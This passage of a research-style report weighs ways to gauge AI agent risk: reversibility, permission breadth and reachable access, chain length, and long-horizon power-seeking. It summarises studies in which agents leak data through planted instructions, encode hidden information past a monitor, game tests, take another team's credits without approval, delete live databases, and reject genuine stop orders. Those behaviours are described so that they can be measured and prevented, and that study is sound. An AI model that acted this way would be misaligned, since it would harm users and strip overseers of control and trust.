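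No comparable rule exists for lost trust. A firm can correct every false statement its agent made to customers and still lose those customers, even if no single action in the log looks irreversible.

Reversible actions can also add up to an irreversible loss. Suppose a service keeps the last 30 earlier versions of a document. An agent can undo each small edit, but the 31st pushes out the original. Labeling saves as reversible misses this loss, and so does scoring the chain by its least reversible step, because every step looks harmless. Relative reachability would register the loss at the 31st edit, since the original could be recovered before that edit but not after it. A practical check could do the same by looking at which versions remain at each edit, instead of relying on a preassigned label for the tool.

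Irreversibility is harder to game than length. Packing 5,000 edits into one script shortens the chain but does not back up the files. A check based on action names is still easy to evade, because an agent that may not delete a file might overwrite it with a blank one. A preview of effects would reveal that. Developers could also claim that an action is reversible without checking that the reversal works. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit, which is a saved change in the version-control program Git. It worked in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, however, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

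## Is the breadth of an agent's permissions a better measure of risk?

An agent's permissions are the systems, data and powers it is allowed to use. A check for irreversibility has to judge each action as it comes up, but permissions take effect earlier because they determine which actions are possible. An agent that can only read a copy of a customer database cannot delete the original, however many actions it takes.

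Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out computer security's principle of least privilege, which calls for every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It also recommended denying access by default, so that somebody has to grant each permission instead of remembering to withhold it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents usually reverse this default. Once installed, they can use the files, credentials and network connections of whoever runs them.

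Limits on access work the same way whether an agent makes a mistake, obeys an attacker or pursues aims of its own. But something other than the model has to enforce them. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, telling an agent not to use a destructive command leaves the command available.

### Granted, used and reachable access

Suppose a firm asks an agent to summarise customer complaints and lets it read a folder of 200 documents. The agent opens 30 of them. One of the unopened documents contains the password to the firm's mail server, and some of the messages on that server contain passwords to other systems. The firm has granted access to 200 documents and the agent has used 30, but the agent can reach the mail server and every system those passwords unlock.

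The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach. A hijacked agent can use a password within its reach even if nobody meant it to, and so can an agent that is merely stuck, as the one at PocketOS was when it found a token. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this the agent's effective authority, meaning every operation it can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

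Reachable access can grow in rounds:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ C(Rₖ)

Here R₀ is the granted access, and C(Rₖ) is everything that can be opened with the credentials stored in Rₖ. In the example, R₀ is the folder, R₁ adds the mail server, and R₂ adds the systems whose passwords are in the mail. The access stops growing when another round adds nothing.

To measure reachable access, someone would have to search everything the agent can read for credentials, find out what each one opens, and then search there too. The result would be out of date as soon as an employee saved another password, and it would miss unknown software flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to have no internet access. A list of granted permissions is easy to obtain, but an agent may be able to do far more damage than those permissions would allow.

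### How much access agents have

Accounts and software are usually granted more access than their jobs require. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. These figures are not specific to agents, but agents often inherit the same arrangements. If a user connects an agent to GitHub with a common type of token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (project store) the user can access. The agent needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

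Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) say that agents in companies usually run with the access of the employee who created them. An agent that a senior administrator builds to tidy a calendar may therefore be able to do whatever the administrator can.

The extensions that people add to agents have a similar problem. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, did more than their purpose required. A skill's own list of permissions would not reliably reveal this, because a skill can access far more than it lists. A phone app cannot use a permission it has not requested, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a skill's permission field restricts nothing.

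Granting access only when an agent asks for it may not limit its access much, since one developer found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Models are not yet good at setting the limits themselves either. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested models on 120 command-line tasks and found that leading models often left out permissions the task needed while granting others it did not. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of error more consistently.

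### Why combinations matter more than counts

An agent with many permissions can be less dangerous than one with few. An agent that has 50 permissions, each to read a public weather service, can hardly hurt anyone, while three well-chosen permissions can be enough to send the entire contents of a mailbox to a stranger. Even for a single task, counting permissions may not identify the safest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for sets of permissions from which nothing could be removed without making the task impossible. About 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's office services, had more than one such set. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so someone would have to decide which operations were less dangerous.

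*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination for an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in text they read, so instructions planted in the untrusted content can lead the agent to collect the private data and send it out.

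An email assistant has all three by nature, since it can read private mail, receive messages from anyone, and send mail. The attack takes three actions: the agent opens the attacker's message, searches the mailbox for a password-reset email, and forwards it. Removing the obvious ways to send data out may not be enough, because even loading an image or a web page can leak it. Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

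Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check. For example, a travel assistant may search the web and see a customer's details if it asks before every booking. A research assistant may browse and fill in forms freely if it has no private data.

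Meta's rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because it covers any change of state, such as deleting a file. But it addresses only attacks through planted text. Meta's third example is a coding agent that is allowed to change live company systems as long as it reads only trusted material. This agent could follow the rule and still delete the company's database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, which caused most of the sudden deletions described earlier.

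The trifecta often appears only when a user connects several harmless-looking products. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They found that 370 servers had at least one of the three capabilities, but only two had all three. Inspecting servers one at a time would therefore miss nearly every dangerous combination. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer-support system for everyday work and unknowingly creates a way to steal data from all of them.

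Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three tools each, one for reading outside content, one for accessing private data and one for sending it away. They set an agent to act without asking for approval, gave it a routine task such as fetching a web page, and planted instructions in what it would read. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

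### What narrower permissions prevent and cost

Few firms would narrow their agents' permissions if doing so made the agents useless. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of narrowing permissions on 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has added text to the notice telling the agent to redirect a different standing payment. Both changes use the same tool, so a limit on which tools the agent may use cannot block the attack without also blocking the rent change.

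Most tests of this kind record whether an attack succeeded. Sharma and colleagues instead checked each protective system against thousands of actions that the tasks did not need, to see which it would allow. They gave more weight to actions that were irreversible or affected other people, so an unnecessary payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at the user's own balance. They called an attack "left open" if the system would have allowed every action the attack required. They also ran agents on the tasks without attacks, and compared how many tasks the agents completed with and without the system.

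| Limit on the agent | Unneeded access left open, weighted by harm | Attacks left open | Tasks completed without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 609 of 609 | – |
| Only the tools the task needs | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
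| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| Exact limits, written from the answer key | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | – |

Withholding tools that a task did not need closed off 84% of the attacks without blocking any required action. The remaining reduction depended on limiting what the agent could do with each tool, and the effect of those limits on task completion varied widely. AC4A and Progent left similar amounts of access open, but agents completed 35 percentage points fewer tasks under AC4A and no fewer under Progent. *Progent* (2025) describes a system where a model writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more, which probably helps agents complete their tasks. Claude Code's auto mode, which lets a model decide whether each action may go ahead, was the most permissive of the five products and reduced task completion only slightly. Willison says it is now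 the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans.

An attack that the permissions allow can still fail, because the agent may ignore the planted text. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports live attacks on Progent and on its own system, using the same collection of tasks. None succeeded, and the agents still completed about 59% of banking tasks and 87–89% of office tasks while under attack. People wrote Progent's policies for that experiment, whereas a model wrote them for Sharma and colleagues. The results are therefore compatible, but the lack of successful attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the agent may still have the permissions an attack needs.

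Limiting an agent's permissions by task removes much more access than limiting them by department. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used written tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, each weighted by risk. Giving each agent only its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a small model that predicted what each task needed raised this to 84.4%, but 23 of the 100 test tasks then lacked a permission they required, compared with two under the departmental limits. No agent carried out the tasks, so these figures measure access, not harm.

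Noyan also tried banning risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, in case an attacker got around the small model. In the three affected departments, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted access and blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions. A ban that applied only when an agent had used one permission and tried to use the other would let most of these tasks through, though Noyan has not tested one. It would have to track what the agent had already done, so it could not rely on permissions alone.

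Real restrictions also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with full access to their test machines and then with limits on network connections, writable folders and administrator powers. Under the limits, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, partly because seven tasks had become impossible. The average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%.

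Even when the agents succeeded, they needed 14% more tool calls than on the same tasks without limits. They often built a missing tool from scratch because they could not download it. The restrictions therefore lengthened the agents' chains while reducing the damage the agents could do. A regulator judging these agents by chain length would have concluded that tighter security made them more dangerous. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much security the limits provided, but blocking writes to system folders rules out some kinds of damage.

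### Equal access, different agents

The advantage of granted access as a proxy is that one can inspect it before deployment. Reachable access limits the harm an agent can do, even if the agent is malicious. But two agents with identical access can differ greatly in how likely they are to cause that worst-case harm.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their attack with different models, using five programs to run them and three wordings of the planted text. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked none. Zero leaks in 75 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%, and a determined attacker would try other wordings. Even so, ranking the models by access alone would have missed this difference and rated all three as equally risky.

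Models also differ in how they use the same access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six would have worked. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 64.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%.

Broad access is also often what makes an agent useful. An email assistant needs to read new messages, see old ones and send replies. *ASTELD* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a personal agent that has the whole trifecta by design, along with full control of the computer it runs on. Overly narrow access can also cause errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays the experience of only one organisation, where agents with too little access reasoned from an incomplete picture, while those with too much turned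 small mistakes into large ones. An agent that cannot look at the live system could plausibly repair the wrong thing.

An agent can cause some harms with almost no access. A customer-service agent that can only write replies could still persuade an employee to switch off a security check, or a customer to send money to a fraudster. Through the employee, the agent can use powers that no list of its own permissions would include.

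A developer can also evade a rule about combinations by dividing the work between agents. One agent could read incoming mail and search the mailbox, and another could send whatever the first passes on. Each has no more than two of Meta's properties, yet a planted instruction can pass from one to the other. Parkinson and colleagues would prevent this by making helper agents inherit the risky properties of the session that started them.

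### What chain length adds

Permissions fix the worst case for some kinds of harm but not for others. If an agent is allowed to delete one database, it can do so only once, so further actions don't increase the loss. But if it is allowed to issue refunds of up to $500 each, it can pay out $5,000 in ten actions and $500,000 in a thousand. The total loss then depends on how many refunds it issues, unless a separate cap is set on the total.

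More actions can also extend an agent's reach. In the complaints folder example, the agent has to find the password and log in to the mail server before it can search for more passwords, and each further round takes more actions. An agent that stops early may never get beyond R₁. But the number of actions is a poor guide to how far an agent has got, because one agent may take hundreds of actions reading complaints while another finds the password in the first document it opens.

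Access can also accumulate during a run. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes permissions that a coding agent needs for one part of a job and keeps after finishing that part. After someone revokes them, whatever the agent has read may remain in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat a session as having handled private data or untrusted text until somebody discards the context, even if the agent no longer has access to either. By this standard, an agent that looked safe at every moment might have acquired the whole trifecta by its fiftieth action.

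The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows most clearly how an agent's behaviour can change while its permissions stay the same. They made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that did not require a broader tool to fix. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in five of the 544 tasks (0.9%). It switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks, about 2.4% of the runs that had not yet used a broad tool, and after trying two in 35 tasks, at least 6.7% of the runs that still had not.

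The rise followed failures, so it doesn't show that a long run of successful actions would have the same effect. A supervisor would do better to count an agent's failed attempts than its actions when judging when it is likely to reach for more power than it needs.

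## Do planning far ahead and acquiring resources signal danger?

An agent may seek broader access because a narrow tool has just failed, or because it expects the access to be useful much later. Researchers who fear a loss of human control worry most about agents that seek access for the second reason, because they are planning far ahead. Counting actions does not identify these agents, since an agent can take a thousand steps without planning far ahead, or take a single step for the effect it will have in a year.

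### How heavily an agent weighs the future

*Agent Design Space*, part of an AI textbook, calls an agent myopic if it looks only one step ahead. A doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans for two stages, and the module that keeps a legged robot upright plans to keep running forever. Nobody has reason to fear that module, so a long planning horizon isn't dangerous by itself.

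Theorists usually use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, to describe how an agent weighs future rewards. A reward received after t steps counts for γᵗ times its size. For example, an agent might have to choose between collecting 1 unit of reward now and spending four steps gaining access to a larger account, then collecting 10 units.

| Discount factor | Present value of the 10 units | What the agent does |
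|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.63 | Takes 1 unit now |
| 0.9 | 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6 | Gains the access first |

The two agents have the same abilities and opportunity, and differ only in how much they care about later rewards. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.56. Because the factor applies per step, it doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size, whether the steps are commands a second apart or monthly budgets.

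### Why many goals call for the same means

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would want many of the same things. Money, access and continued operation help with most goals, and a switched-off agent can't pursue any. Capable agents are therefore likely to seek these things even if nobody asks them to. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

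Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of part of this claim. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, and its goal is represented by a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward, where later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the goal, and look for actions that are optimal for most goals.

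They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

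If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With ten states to choose from, its power is 10/11, and with a hundred, 100/101. More options always add power here, but going from ten to a hundred adds less than going from one to two.

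The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can turn left into a room with one resting place or right into a room with two. If left is better for some goal, swapping the reward of the left-hand place with that of a particular place on the right produces a goal for which right is better. Every goal that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so among all the rearrangements of the same rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left. The argument works whenever the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other.

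Few realistic environments have enough symmetry for this to work at every discount factor γ. The conditions are much easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. For example, an agent might be able to switch itself off or walk down a corridor to any of nine places where it can stay. With random goals and γ = 0, it compares only the two states one step away, so switching itself off is best half the time. With γ close to 1, it compares ten final states, and switching itself off is best one time in ten.

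Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Power in their sense can also make an agent more careful. Their results suggest that an agent with almost any of the goals they consider, though not all, has a reason not to break a vase immediately, because it would lose the options an intact vase offers.

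### How much follows for real agents

The theorem applies to optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also counts all rearrangements of a goal equally, although developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but reply that reinforcement learning is meant to bring agents closer to optimal behaviour, and that developers may find it hard to specify goals that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

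In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

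Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose a developer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, going there is now the best choice under most goals, which would make the danger easy to remove. If someone replies that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour. This is a good objection to figures such as the one in ten above, which depend on how the modeller divides up the world. It is weaker against the simpler point that an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to keep running.

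In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with random desires and calculates which choices those desires would favour. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings more resources. Over a series of choices, though, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping later choices open. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires, but none towards acquiring resources as such. For example, hoarding resources would delay an agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible.

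Gallow's results differ from Turner and colleagues' partly because he allows an agent to have desires about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π may not want to interrupt the calculation to acquire more computers. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the biases Gallow accepts, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

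Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. For example, if an agent gives up access to a database for a larger budget, it is unclear whether it has gained power.

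Assuming that agents have random goals is a weak basis for predictions on either side, because developers train agents to finish tasks. If those tasks are long and need money or computers, training may favour agents that acquire these resources, but it may also teach agents to respect a budget. Neither Gallow's proofs nor the theorem can determine which effect is stronger, and Gallow calls for more careful empirical work.

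### A ban based on training resources

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, doubt that testing can supply the evidence for the most capable planners. They focus on the agents that worry Osogami most, long-term planners that plan far better than people. They argue that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests would be unlikely to uncover this. They would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them.

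Regulators would need to know which systems the ban covers. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. They do not say how much is enough, and Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific measure they suggest. A ban on building a system has to apply before the system exists, when a regulator can check the planned computation but has no behaviour to observe. If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, waiting for the finished agent would not help much either.

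Compute does not measure how far ahead a model plans, however. A developer could use the same amount of compute to train a model to answer single questions or to run a business for a year. A regulator could also ask what the developer plans to reward, and how long after an action the reward arrives. The answers would not show how the finished model plans, but they would address the long planning horizon that makes such agents worrying.

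### Short-sighted training for long chains

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MONA* to prevent reward hacking by changing what developers reward. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designer would not want. Some reward hacks need several steps, the first of which only sets up the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent such a plan because later rewards count towards the value of earlier actions.

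Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes those later rewards from the calculation. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + overseer's approval

This is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens. In the earlier choice, an agent trained this way would take its 1 unit immediately unless the overseer valued the first step towards the larger account at more than 1 unit. The agent can still take a long chain of actions towards a later result, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

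In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that a trivial program would pass. With the new method, it earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on separate high-quality tests.

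In another experiment, a model that reviewed loan applications learned under ordinary training to encode applicants' nationality in its notes in a way that a monitor missed. In a simple grid world, an agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. The new method prevented both. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so the evidence for longer chains comes from the grid world.

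The method does not stop an agent from flattering or misleading its overseer in a single step. If the overseer bases approval on observed outcomes, multi-step hacks can return. An agent may also miss excellent plans that its overseer doesn't understand, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

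Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. A regulator therefore couldn't tell how far ahead a finished agent plans from the discount factor used in training alone.

### What current models acquire

Acquiring resources is easier to observe than planning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and remain there. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that success on simplified versions of such tasks rose from under 5%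 in 2023 to over 60% by mid-2025.

Those results concern what models can do. Two tests from 2026 examine what they choose to do while working on something else.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a cloud-computing budget was running out. The agent could cut back services or request more money, but it could also take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could submit work through an account it had not been assigned, which had a larger computing quota. Some other shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown controls.

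The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Four of the eight versions of the jobs show what mattered most:

| Status of the shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted, useful | Works | 17 of 210 |
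| Permitted, useless | Works | 1 of 210 |

Agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped, which supports the idea that they acquire resources because they are useful. But the shortcut helped with the assigned task, and the experiment did not test whether agents seek resources regardless of their goal. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the agent had tried the official procedure first. When the procedure was blocked, for example, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. The 5.1% figure overstates how often agents disobeyed, because it includes 18 runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut.

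In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models administered a simulated computer system in runs of ten tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. An AI judge checked for power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Unneeded acquisition of resources averaged only 0.87% before correction. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to acquire privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates probably don't result from the judge missing obvious cases.

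The rate rose with the number of turns, from 1.0% on tasks that took five turns or fewer to 8.7% on those that took 16 to 20. The link held among attempts at the same task, so it cannot come only from some tasks being both long and tempting. But an attempt that goes badly also takes more turns, and the search for another way to finish the task may explain both the extra turns and the power-seeking. The link was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and absent for four other models. One of those four, Grok 4 Fast, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It had no confirmed power-seeking, but it completed at most 43% of its tasks.

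Power-seeking or deceptive reasoning does not always become more common as training continues. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, that its developers had released from many stages of training. They gave each version the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown and hacking. The share of answers containing power-seeking or deceptive reasoning was 25% after training on example answers and 38% after training on preferences. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end.

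The height of the peak is uncertain, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that stage. The prompts tested what the model wrote, not what it did with tools. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions in areas such as mathematics and coding, so the fall doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded plans that take months.

All these tests are short, given that the worry is about agents that plan far ahead. Azarm and colleagues suggest that even ten tasks in a row may give an agent too little time to benefit from accumulating control, and recommend tests that last days or weeks.

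### Would unneeded acquisition make a good alarm?

An alarm that goes off when an agent acquires resources it doesn't need is attractive mainly because it could warn people before any damage is done. At PocketOS, a system that stopped the agent from using a token nobody had given it would have prevented the deletion. But the alarm would not have gone off for the agent that emptied a personal website's database, because the user had already connected that agent to the live database.

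To use such an alarm, somebody has to decide what a task needs. Azarm and colleagues compared each agent's actions with the minimum required. They found their AI judge too strict at first, so they adjusted it to ignore, among other things, the use of administrator powers where this was standard practice. Most employers would also approve of an engineer who reserves a spare server in case the first one fails, even though this exceeds the minimum.

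An agent's confusion can also cause false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking in the test, but it often mistook a visible list of future tasks for permission to start on them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal in a grid that contained a key but no door, and the useless key still systematically influenced its behaviour.

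Resistance to a stop order is also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the security alerts that told it to abandon its work, even though they contained the right code. It argued that an attacker must have stolen the code. Azarm and colleagues scored this behavior separately from power-seeking. Resistance from either cause would be a serious problem for an operator who needed the agent to stop, but the remedy for excessive suspicion is a more trustworthy stop signal.

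Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if real cases are rare enough. The AI judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, or 0.4%. If only one task in 10,000 involved real power-seeking, a judge with that error rate would raise about 40 false alarms for every real case. A company could easily have people review the roughly 41 flagged tasks in every 10,000, but it would be a mistake to treat each flag as proof of a dangerous agent.

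The alarm would work worst against the agents that Cohen and colleagues fear most. A far-sighted agent could wait for jobs that justify the access it wants, ask for it openly, and never exceed what the current task needs. Its behavior after the task might reveal more. An agent that wanted another team's computing quota only to finish a job has no use for it afterwards, so a developer could give agents an easy way to return what they have acquired and see which of them keep it. Some would keep it out of neglect, as coding agents already do with permissions that nobody revokes. But if an agent went out of its way to keep access after its task ended, that would be better evidence of a long planning horizon than any count of its actions.

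## How do length, access and reversibility combine?

If an agent keeps another team's computing quota after its job has ended, the harm it does will depend on how often it uses the quota, what it can reach with it and whether anyone can undo the results. A simple model combines these factors:

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − cᵢ)sᵢ

The expected harm of a run, H, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − cᵢ)sᵢ over all its actions. For action i, pᵢ is the chance that it goes wrong, cᵢ is the chance that somebody catches the error and repairs it in time, and sᵢ is the severity of the harm if nobody does. Chain length is the number of terms in the sum. Access mostly affects severity, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Reversibility affects the chance of repair.

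*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds a similar formula by analogy with bank lending, where the expected loss depends on the chance of default, the share of the debt the bank fails to recover and the amount owed. It splits the chance of repair into the chance that somebody notices the problem in time and the chance that they can then fix it. A perfect backup is therefore no use if nobody notices the deletion before the backup expires.

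### Two runs in numbers

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Each action has a 0.1% chance of an error that nobody catches, and such an error costs $10. The expected harm is 400 × 0.001 × $10, or $4. Another agent takes three actions on a live system, each with a 1% chance of an uncaught error that costs $500,000. Its expected harm is 3 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $15,000. (All these figures are invented.)

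Each sandbox action adds one cent of expected harm and each live action adds $5,000, so the sandbox run would need 1.5 million actions to match the live run. If one agent did both jobs in a single run of 403 actions, halving the sandbox work would reduce expected harm by only $2, while dropping one live action would reduce it by $5,000. A backup could reduce it by even more. If somebody noticed 90% of the errors on the live system and could repair 95% of those, the expected harm of the three live actions would fall from $15,000 to $2,175.

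Length matters much more when access stays the same. With a 1% chance of an independent error per action, the chance of at least one error is 3% over three actions and 95% over 300. The expected number of errors rises from 0.03 to 3, so if each error costs a different customer $500,000, the expected harm rises a hundredfold, from $15,000 to $1.5 million. But if any error would destroy the same $500,000 database, that loss can happen only once, and the expected harm rises about 32-fold, to roughly $475,000.

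If every step has the same small chance of being harmful, doubling the number of steps before a review slightly less than doubles the chance of a harmful action. With a 1% chance per step, for example, going from three steps to six raises the total from 2.97% to 5.85%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* goes too far when it states that the total more than doubles if the chance per step is small. That can happen only if the chance per step rises during the run.

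### Actions as kilometres

Road-safety researchers have long made the same distinction. *Identifying and improving exposure measures* (2008), a report from the University of Adelaide, uses the equation "number of crashes = rate × exposure", where exposure can be distance travelled or time spent travelling. A lorry driver who covers 100,000 kilometres a year will probably have more crashes than somebody who covers 1,000, but may well have fewer per kilometre. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* adds a third factor, consequence, to explain the number of deaths and injuries. In the model of an agent's run, the number of actions is the exposure, p(1 − c) is the rate and s is the consequence.

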